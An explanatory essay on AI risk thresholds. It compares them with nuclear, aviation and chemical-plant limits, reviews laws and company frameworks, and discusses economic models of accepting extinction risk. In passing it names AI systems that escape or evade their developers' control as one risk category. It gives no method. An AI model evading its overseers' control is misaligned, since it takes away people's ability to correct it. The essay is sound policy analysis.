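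The goals also leave out contaminated land. A limit stated only in deaths would miss much of the harm from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where nobody died of acute radiation sickness but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. After the accident, the NRC considered writing a goal for property damage, but in 2013 it decided instead to update its guidance for cost-benefit analysis.

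### Aircraft: one failure in a billion hours

European and US aviation authorities classify aircraft system failures by their worst likely effect and set a maximum frequency for each class. A major failure, which makes the crew's work significantly harder, may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous one, which could seriously injure or kill a few people on board, may happen at most once in 10 million. A catastrophic one, which would usually destroy the aircraft and kill many people, must be "extremely improbable", meaning no more than once in a billion flight hours.

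The billion comes from a short calculation. Accident records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. The authorities wanted new designs to be no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 different potentially catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

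1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single kind of failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the aircraft as a whole. If all the airliners of one type flew 50 million hours between them, a failure at the limit would have a 5% chance of happening at least once. If 100 different failures were all at the limit, the expected number of accidents over those hours would be five.

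Aviation authorities could base their limit on experience because airliners had flown many millions of hours and sometimes crashed. The limit was meant to keep the known accident rate from rising as aircraft became more complex. When the NRC wrote its safety goals, there were no comparable records for reactor meltdowns, so it compared the risk of death from reactors with the risk from other causes.

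### Why a low probability is not enough

Regulators in all three industries also require particular safety features, and an operator can't usually skip them by calculating that an accident is unlikely. Reactors, for example, need backup power to keep their cooling systems working if the main supply fails. According to the NRC, plants have emergency diesel generators for this reason, and operators must keep the plant within set limits and test the equipment regularly.

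Backup equipment can fail together from a single cause (common-cause failure), and so can copies of one AI model. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators. Regulators therefore require engineers to separate backup equipment and protect it against shared threats, as well as install enough of it.

Reactors also need a containment, which is a strong, sealed building around the reactor that keeps radioactive material inside if the core melts. It worked at Three Mile Island, where roughly half the core melted but very little radioactive material escaped. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl had no comparable building.

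The advisory committee's 1980 proposal gave a statistical reason for requiring containment as well as a low chance of core damage. The committee thought it would be very hard to show convincingly that a core would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years, because earthquakes, sabotage and other events could make several systems fail together. To show that a large release would happen less than once in 100,000 years, engineers could try to prove that the core melts that rarely. It is easier to find evidence for two weaker claims, that the core melts no more than once in 10,000 years and that the containment fails in no more than 1 in 10 meltdowns. For some newer designs, the NRC has also set a non-probabilistic goal that the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage in the more likely severe accidents.

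Chauncey Starr, who worked for the US electricity industry's research institute, argued in 1981 that a power company's financial interest would often lead it to demand more safety than the public would, because a meltdown destroys an expensive plant. But this interest does not extend to measures such as a containment building or a site far from a city, which protect the neighbours without saving the reactor. Starr therefore wanted the NRC to set requirements for these measures and otherwise check that companies acted in their own interest. If Starr was right, fixed requirements are probably most useful for measures that protect outsiders but do little for the company that pays for them.

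Aviation regulators don't allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Even if a manufacturer calculates that a valve will fail only once in 10 billion hours, it can't let the aircraft depend on that valve alone. The calculation might be wrong, and a second valve gives some protection if it is.

This rule against single failures works only if the manufacturer correctly identifies which failures are catastrophic. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and the rule did not stop the design. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

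US nuclear regulation is starting to rely more on calculated accident probabilities. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes optional licensing rules for new reactors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved in March 2026. Applicants who use these rules propose their own risk measures and targets. Under the older requirements, calculated accident probabilities mostly play a supplementary role. Under the new rules, they are central to deciding which equipment matters most for safety and how to plan for emergencies, so these decisions will depend more on whether the calculations are right. In July the NRC proposed a much broader change to reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the most consequential in a generation.

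The NRC also proposed in July to drop its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on dose limits instead. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that this would make the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. The change concerns radiation doses, not the frequency of accidents, but the disagreement applies to any limit. A company has no further duty once it meets a fixed limit, but it can never be quite sure it has done everything reasonable.

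### Can a limit line contradict itself?

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines can produce unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. This happens because a plant passes or fails based only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line or goes furthest above it, regardless of the rest of the curve.

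In an example from *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023), the limit for one system is F = 1/N. A system's score is the highest ratio of its frequency to the limit, so a score of 1 is just tolerable and anything higher fails.

- System A has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years. Its score is 0.1 × 10 = 1.
- System B has an accident that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Its score is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

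If a regulator judges the two systems together, the combined limit is 2/N. Accidents that kill at least 10 people have a frequency of 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 a year, which gives a score of 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55. At 100 deaths, the score is 0.01 × 100 / 2 = 0.5. The pair's score is the higher of these, 0.55, so the pair seems to be well within the limit, although each system was exactly at its own limit and neither has changed.

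If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each system would score 1.5 and fail on its own, but the two assessed together would score about 0.83 and pass. A company with two unacceptable plants could therefore get both accepted by persuading the regulator to treat them as one site.

Limit lines can also treat very different risks as equal. Høj compares two systems that both just meet the line F = 0.01/N, which analysts also draw through the British point. One has a single kind of accident and is expected to cause 0.01 deaths a year. The other touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000 and is expected to cause 0.075 deaths a year, 7.5 times as many.

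Evans and Verlander would prefer regulators to minimise the expected harm from accidents, giving large accidents extra weight if society wants it. Expected harm does not have the same inconsistency, because the harm from separate systems can be added together. Systems A and B each cause one expected death a year, so together they cause two. A limit of one expected death a year per system therefore gives the same answer whether the regulator judges them separately or together.

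Few regulators use a limit line alone, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. In Britain, an owner who merged two plants on paper would still be bound by ALARP, which requires any improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But the merger could allow a plant to operate that HSE would otherwise have ruled out. A regulator can also decide in advance what counts as one site, so that companies cannot choose the grouping that suits them.

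Another reply is that anyone using expected harm must state how much worse it is to lose 1,000 people at once than one at a time. Drawing a limit line requires the same choice but makes it less visible. Høj's trillions of francs show what people may be agreeing to when they choose a slope of −2. Stating the weight openly is probably better, even if uncomfortable.

The objection applies only to the limit line, and the F-N curve itself is still useful. If the engineers at the invented chemical plant had overlooked the 1,000-death accident, their estimate of average deaths would have fallen by only about a fifth, and nobody would have found the new figure suspicious. But the F-N curve would have ended at 50 deaths, and an inspector who knew there was a town downwind could have asked why it stopped there.

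## What limits would major-hazard criteria set for AI, and what limits exist now?

The limit lines for chemical plants are formulas, so they give an answer for any number of deaths, including numbers that no chemical plant could cause. For an AI disaster that kills a million people, the British line gives a highest tolerable frequency of

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million a year,

and the Dutch guideline gives

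0.001 / 1,000,000² = 1 in 10^15 a year.

The universe is about 14 billion years old, so the Dutch figure would allow such a disaster about once in 70,000 times that age.

| Deaths | British point extended at slope −1 | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10^15 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

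These figures deserve little trust. HSE based its limit on Canvey Island and an accident that kills 50 people, and it never asked what society would tolerate for a million deaths, which is 20,000 times as many. The Dutch authorities also wrote their guideline for chemical plants, and Hong Kong's line stops at 1,000 deaths.

Regulators disagree widely even about accidents of the size the lines were meant for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The yearly frequency regulators accepted ranged from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The British and Dutch lines have different slopes, so the gap between them grows from a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths to a factor of 10 million at a million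 deaths.

People also face a much higher risk of disasters this size from nature. Influenza pandemics that each killed about a million people or more occurred in 1918, 1957 and 1968, about three million times as often as the British line would allow. Unlike those pandemics, though, the release of an AI model is a company's choice.

The British figure is still useful as a rough check because it is the more lenient of the two. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths from AI is 10,000 times what the British line allows, so anyone who would accept that risk needs a justification that a refinery's owner could not give.

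### Compton's three in a million

Physicists on the American atomic bomb project had to consider what risk of killing everyone was acceptable, because some of them worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* repeats the story that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would leave if the chance was higher than 3 in a million.

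The number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959, about seventeen years after the events. Compton's memoir, published three years before the interview, describes the worry but doesn't give the number. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later objected that they had shown ignition to be impossible, so there was no probability to compare with a limit. The story is therefore weak evidence of what Compton decided during the war, and no evidence that the project had a numerical safety rule.

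Taken at face value, Compton's limit is far looser than the ones for chemical plants. With today's population of 8 billion, a 3 in a million chance of killing everyone means 24,000 expected deaths. That chance is about 2.4 million times the yearly chance the British line gives for 8 billion deaths. However, Compton was considering a single decision, and he feared that Nazi Germany would otherwise get the bomb first. A routine activity that continues every year should have a stricter limit.

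### A refinery's risk matrix

A former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote the article that retells Compton's story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it as the writer's own opinion.

Refineries sort their risks on a grid of probability and severity called a risk matrix. Each step in probability is a factor of ten, so engineers can place a risk without an exact estimate. By one rough account, the highest risk that a well-run American refinery routinely accepts from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death, which is about the average American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash. A company might tolerate a somewhat higher risk while it arranges repairs, but it may shut the whole plant if the risk is severe enough. Astronauts knowingly accept far more risk. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is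 a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew.

The paper then plots human extinction from AI, using a probability of 5% to 10% from a 2023 survey of AI experts, and the risk falls far outside the usual grid. The paper concludes that a mature industry would stop work at once and resume only when its best experts agreed on a much lower probability.

As the article acknowledges, the survey figure covers the whole field over an unstated period, whereas a refinery's figure covers one source of risk in one year. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over 50 years and ten companies, each company's share would be 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as the refinery's routine figure. The AI company's risk would still look far worse, because the refinery accepts that chance of killing one person, while the AI company would be accepting the same chance of killing everyone.

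### What would the limit apply to?

HSE's limit applies to one site. For AI, the equivalent could be a release, a developer or the whole industry. Suppose that ten developers each make five releases a year, and that a regulator adopts the British figure for a million deaths:

| The limit of 1 in 100 million a year applies to | What the whole industry may do |
|---|---|
| Each release | 1 in 2 million a year |
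| Each developer | 1 in 10 million a year |
| The whole industry | 1 in 100 million a year |

If the limit applied to each release or each company, every new one would add to the public's total risk. A limit for the whole industry avoids this and is probably the right one for a disaster that could reach anyone. But someone would have to divide the total among releases, and in this example each would get 1 in 5 billion.

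Regulators have divided a total risk limit among separate hazards before. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US rules for rocket launches used to set limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. This keeps the total about the same and gives companies more freedom to choose which danger to reduce.

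The regulator also has to decide which causes of harm count toward the limit. At a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. That would include many remote effects, so Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit could cover only direct ones. It would then include harm from criminals who use the model but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it. The US nuclear regulator left sabotage out of its safety goals because it couldn't measure the risk. An AI limit that left out misuse would miss many of the disasters that people worry about.

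The period a limit covers also matters. A limit on harm within twelve months of a model's release would fit a company's yearly planning, but it could miss an attack with a biological weapon, because a group using the model to develop one may need several years.

### Total risk or added risk?

For dangers that existed long before language models, such as attempts to make biological weapons, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, which is the increase that a model causes. They would measure this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. When AI creates a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes its operators' control, the marginal risk and the total risk are the same.

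The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models as the baseline. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the chance of a disaster by up to 10% over its predecessor. After 20 models the chance could be 6.7 times as high, and after 50 it could be 117 times as high, even though every model met the rule.

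European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe overall. Repeated comparisons therefore can't increase the level of risk.

Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models makes some sense, because a company protects few people by withholding its model if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy said that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Koessler and colleagues add that companies might also count models they expect their competitors to release, so each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

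### From a risk limit to a capability limit

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk limits. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. Companies can test for a capability, but nobody can directly observe a 1 in 100 million risk. However, a capability threshold doesn't include the probability of harm, so nobody can use it to judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

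Koessler and colleagues propose using one to set the other:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, as a probability and a severity of harm.
2. Work out the paths by which a model could lead to that harm, and estimate the probability of each step.
3. Find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back below.
4. Test models for that capability.

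An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a virus that would kill a million people, and that each has a 1 in a million chance of success without AI. With full help from a new model, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The model's safeguards block all but 1 in 100 attempts to get that help. The added risk is then about

10 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 a year.

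If the regulator allows an added risk of 1 in 100 million, the model's added risk is 1,000 times the limit. The company could improve its safeguards until they fail once in 100,000 attempts. Or it could keep the present safeguards and release only models that raise a group's chance of success by no more than a tenth, from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million. That increase would be the capability threshold, and the company would need to find a test score that corresponds to it.

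Both options would be hard to verify. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure to show that its safeguards fail less than once in 100,000. Attempts on the same model are not independent, because a trick that works once will probably work again. The number of groups and their chances of success are also guesses. If there were 100 groups instead of ten, the risk would be ten times as high.

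Koessler and colleagues recognise this and recommend that, until the estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for more tests. They also worry that companies would produce low estimates to stay within the limits. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

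Even an unreliable limit has advantages. A company that writes it down in advance can't decide after the tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Stating cyber and biological risks in the same units would also show whether a company spends most of its effort on the smaller risk. Some laws use training compute, the amount of calculation it took to train a model, which is easier to measure than risk or capability. Koessler and colleagues consider it suitable only for picking out models that need a closer look, as the EU's AI Act does at 10^25 operations.

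### Do AI thresholds weaken older safety standards?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but replacing its methods with vaguer ones. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute and are mainly concerned with military uses of AI.

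In their account of established practice, the public's representatives decide how much risk is tolerable, and engineers show whether a system meets that standard. This account draws on Chauncey Starr, who held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. AI companies instead choose their own thresholds and judge whether they have met them.

Their example of changed vocabulary is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In other industries, companies use it to show that a system meets an existing target. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to help set the target, so the company could end up judging its model against a standard drawn from its own argument.

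Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with safety integrity levels, a reliability scale for equipment such as an emergency shut-off. The lowest of the four levels allows the equipment to fail up to 1 time in 10 when someone needs it, and the highest allows up to 1 in 10,000. In the virus example, safeguards that fail 1 time in 100 would be on the border between the two lowest levels, and the 1 in 100,000 that the limit required would be at the strictest end of the highest level.

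The criticism of who sets risk limits is convincing, and Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. The criticism is strongest where a standard already exists. If the army buys an AI system to help select targets, the supplier should have to state how often the system fails at that task, even if it scores well on general tests.

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that safety can be assessed only for a specific use, as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. That approach works less well for misuse, because the criminal chooses the use. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss extinction from AI as speculative, and they point to no older standard for a model that helps someone start a pandemic. No industry had a limit for that case, so AI companies have not weakened one.

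### Laws that state a severity without a probability

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. HSE's limit on societal risk also uses 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency, which SB 53 does not.

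The definition determines which risks a company has to address in its published safety framework, and it doesn't forbid anything either. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A company that believed its model had a 1% chance of killing a million people could still release it under SB 53 if its framework allowed the release and the company made the required disclosures.

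The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further, barring companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on disclosure and also sets no limit on probability.

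Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code must set its own criteria in advance for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and must not proceed if the risk is too high. The criteria must define levels of risk by what the company's models can do, and may include estimates of probability and harm.

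The code also requires a safety margin, which is unusual among AI rules. Ziosi and colleagues say the margin must allow for tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities, improvements made after testing, and people who get round the safeguards. In the virus example, a company that thought its safeguards failed 1 time in 100 might have to plan for 1 in 20. Many company frameworks still have no such margin. The code allows risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. Two companies could therefore accept very different risks and both comply.

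### What companies say they will accept

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company stated the risk it would accept as both a probability and a severity of harm.

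Some of them had half of it:

- OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- xAI set a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but had none for loss of control.
- Meta described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams, without numbers.
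- Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and defined neither part.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at dozens of times as many deaths as California's legal definition of a catastrophe, so a disaster could meet the state's definition without meeting the company's. Almost no company described asking outsiders or the public how much risk would be acceptable.

The companies' capability thresholds were somewhat more precise. For example, OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. Without such a figure, outsiders could not do even the rough calculation in the virus example.

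Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They judged the frameworks by an ideal that no AI company was close to meeting. SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. They also graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. But a missing probability is easy to check and doesn't depend on how generously anyone marks.

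### Regulators that could block a release

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the US government test frontier models and have the power to block or reverse the release of any that failed. Turan (2026) reported that Amodei compared the models to aircraft and wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation rules include a numerical limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Anthropic's accompanying framework would let governments act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That phrase gives no number for how likely or how severe the harm must be.

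Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, and policymakers would still have to build much of the system, including its thresholds.

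Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a different approach in July. AI companies would fund a standards body under government oversight, as Wall Street firms fund the organisation that polices them. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but passing could later become a condition for selling a model in the United States. The tests would set a limit on capability, and the body's technical experts would in effect decide what level of risk that limit represented.

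The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, as saying that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". The White House was unenthusiastic about formal regulation. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, had said that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The June framework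 had a fourth risk category, AI that speeds up AI development.

Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. No other federal agency could intervene, and the bill would override some state laws on AI, including rules on risk disclosure.

| Rule or proposal | Probability | Severity | Capability | Who could stop a release |
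|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No number | Defined, but only for disclosure | No limit | Nobody under these laws |
| EU code of practice | Company may set one | Company may set one | Company must set levels | The company or the European Commission |
| Company frameworks | No number | Numbers from OpenAI and xAI | Main kind of limit | The company |
| Amodei's June proposal | "Significant" | "Catastrophic" | Tested, with no published limit | The government |
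| Hassabis's standards body | No number | No number | Main kind of limit | The body, once passing is compulsory |
| Anthropic's draft bill | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No limit | A federal judge |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the draft, the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people or that helped criminals commit fraud. This describes the draft fairly, though other laws could cover smaller harms, as they do for most products. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that would also let the government halt dangerous models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let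 Washington block?* mentions a third bill that leading senators from both parties have drafted. Congress had passed none of the three by mid-October.

The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle than the number 50. It fits a model that somebody is already using to prepare an attack. But suppose evaluators agreed that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that killed a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, and 10,000 times the frequency the British line would allow for an event of that size. A judge could still reasonably find that the harm was not imminent and allow the release.

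## Could AI's benefits justify a chance of catastrophe, as a drug's benefits justify its side effects?

California defines a catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage, and the British risk threshold for chemical plants is based on deaths. Neither measure includes the people an AI model might save, whereas drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms.

Suppose a model adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that someone will use it to make a virus that kills a million people. That is 1,000 times the chance the British line allows, so a regulator applying it would block the model. But the expected harm is only ten deaths a year. If doctors and researchers using the model saved 1,000 lives a year, blocking it would lead to 990 more deaths a year on average. A limit based only on harm gives the same result for this model as for an equally dangerous one with no benefits.

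This is the best argument for still asking, as drug regulators do, whether expected benefits outweigh expected harms, even when the harm is a catastrophe. AI might also prevent other catastrophes, for example by helping scientists make vaccines against natural pandemics. But the benefits would have to be very large to justify a risk of extinction, and two researchers have tried to work out how large.

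### How much risk is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built two simple models of this choice. In the first, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Jones chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he calls his risk figures "completely made up".

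Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

v ≤ g / δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, and society should start using AI. As people get richer, v rises, because extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop when v reaches 10.

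How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich the person already is. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
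| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The 1% yearly risk is an invented number, and doubling it to 2% lowers g/δ to 5. Because 5 is below 6, society should then not use AI at all, whatever the value of γ in the table. With logarithmic utility, the answer at 1% was to use AI for 40 years.

In the second model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting in return for different benefits:

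| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a slightly higher risk than 10% growth does. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk, because it would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and, in the model, extra years of life do not lose value as extra goods do. So unless people's appetite for wealth is almost insatiable, the case for accepting a large risk depends on medicine rather than economic growth.

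### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom had long argued that preventing human extinction should be a priority. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reached a much more permissive conclusion by considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky heart surgery, which may kill the patient at once but offers many more years if it succeeds. Not building it isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

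He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would therefore lengthen the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

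The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as researchers make AI safer. His formula for the best date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. For an initial risk of 50%, this gives:

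| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

The less safety research achieves, the more risk the model accepts, because people keep dying during the delay and gain little from it.

One of Bostrom's many variations gives less weight to distant years, assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good, and values each extra year of a long life somewhat less. Under these assumptions, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk reaches 21%.

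He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system is finished, then 25% a year for another year and 5% a year for the following five years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk. He advises developing the system quickly and pausing before deploying it, but adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

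Both Jones and Bostrom assume the benefits they weigh against the risk. When the FDA decided about natalizumab, it had trials showing how many relapses the drug prevented. No trial has shown that AI can halve the death rate or end ageing. If an AI company sought approval on the basis of these benefits, a drug regulator would ask for evidence of them as well as evidence of safety.

### Lives lost to late approval

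Critics of the FDA have argued for decades that it approves drugs too slowly. The advocacy article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* applies this argument to AI. It responded to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who had said that the government might require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs.

The article's main example is propranolol, a beta blocker. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites expert estimates that delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of American deaths each year. These estimates are uncertain, partly because doctors could prescribe propranolol for other conditions once the FDA had approved it for one.

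The argument about officials' incentives is convincing even if the death toll is wrong. When an approved drug kills people, newspapers and the victims' families blame the regulator. When a drug arrives late, few of the people who die know it could have saved them. The article calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". But a fair count must also include the people delay protects. In the early 1960s, the FDA held up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

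For AI, whether the benefits justify the risk depends on the size of the catastrophe. About 62 million people die each year. If a new model would prevent 1% of those deaths, which is probably very optimistic for a single release, a one-month delay would result in about 52,000 more deaths. To justify that, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by more than 5 percentage points. But if the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, a reduction of about 1 in 150,000 would be enough.

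The 52,000 figure also applies only if people have no other model to use. A regulator should count only the lives the new model would save beyond those saved by models already on sale, just as the FDA compared natalizumab with existing treatments. And delaying the model by a month may not delay a cure by a month. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of human-level general ability would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need clinical trials and time to reach patients.

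### One launch date for everyone

Unlike patients offered natalizumab infusions, people could not opt out of a superintelligence that kills everyone. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the paper's comparison to surgery leaves out the patient's wishes, because a planner decides when to operate. Bostrom replied that the calculation can help whoever makes the decision.

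The mathematician Olle Häggström criticised the paper for not mentioning consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000.

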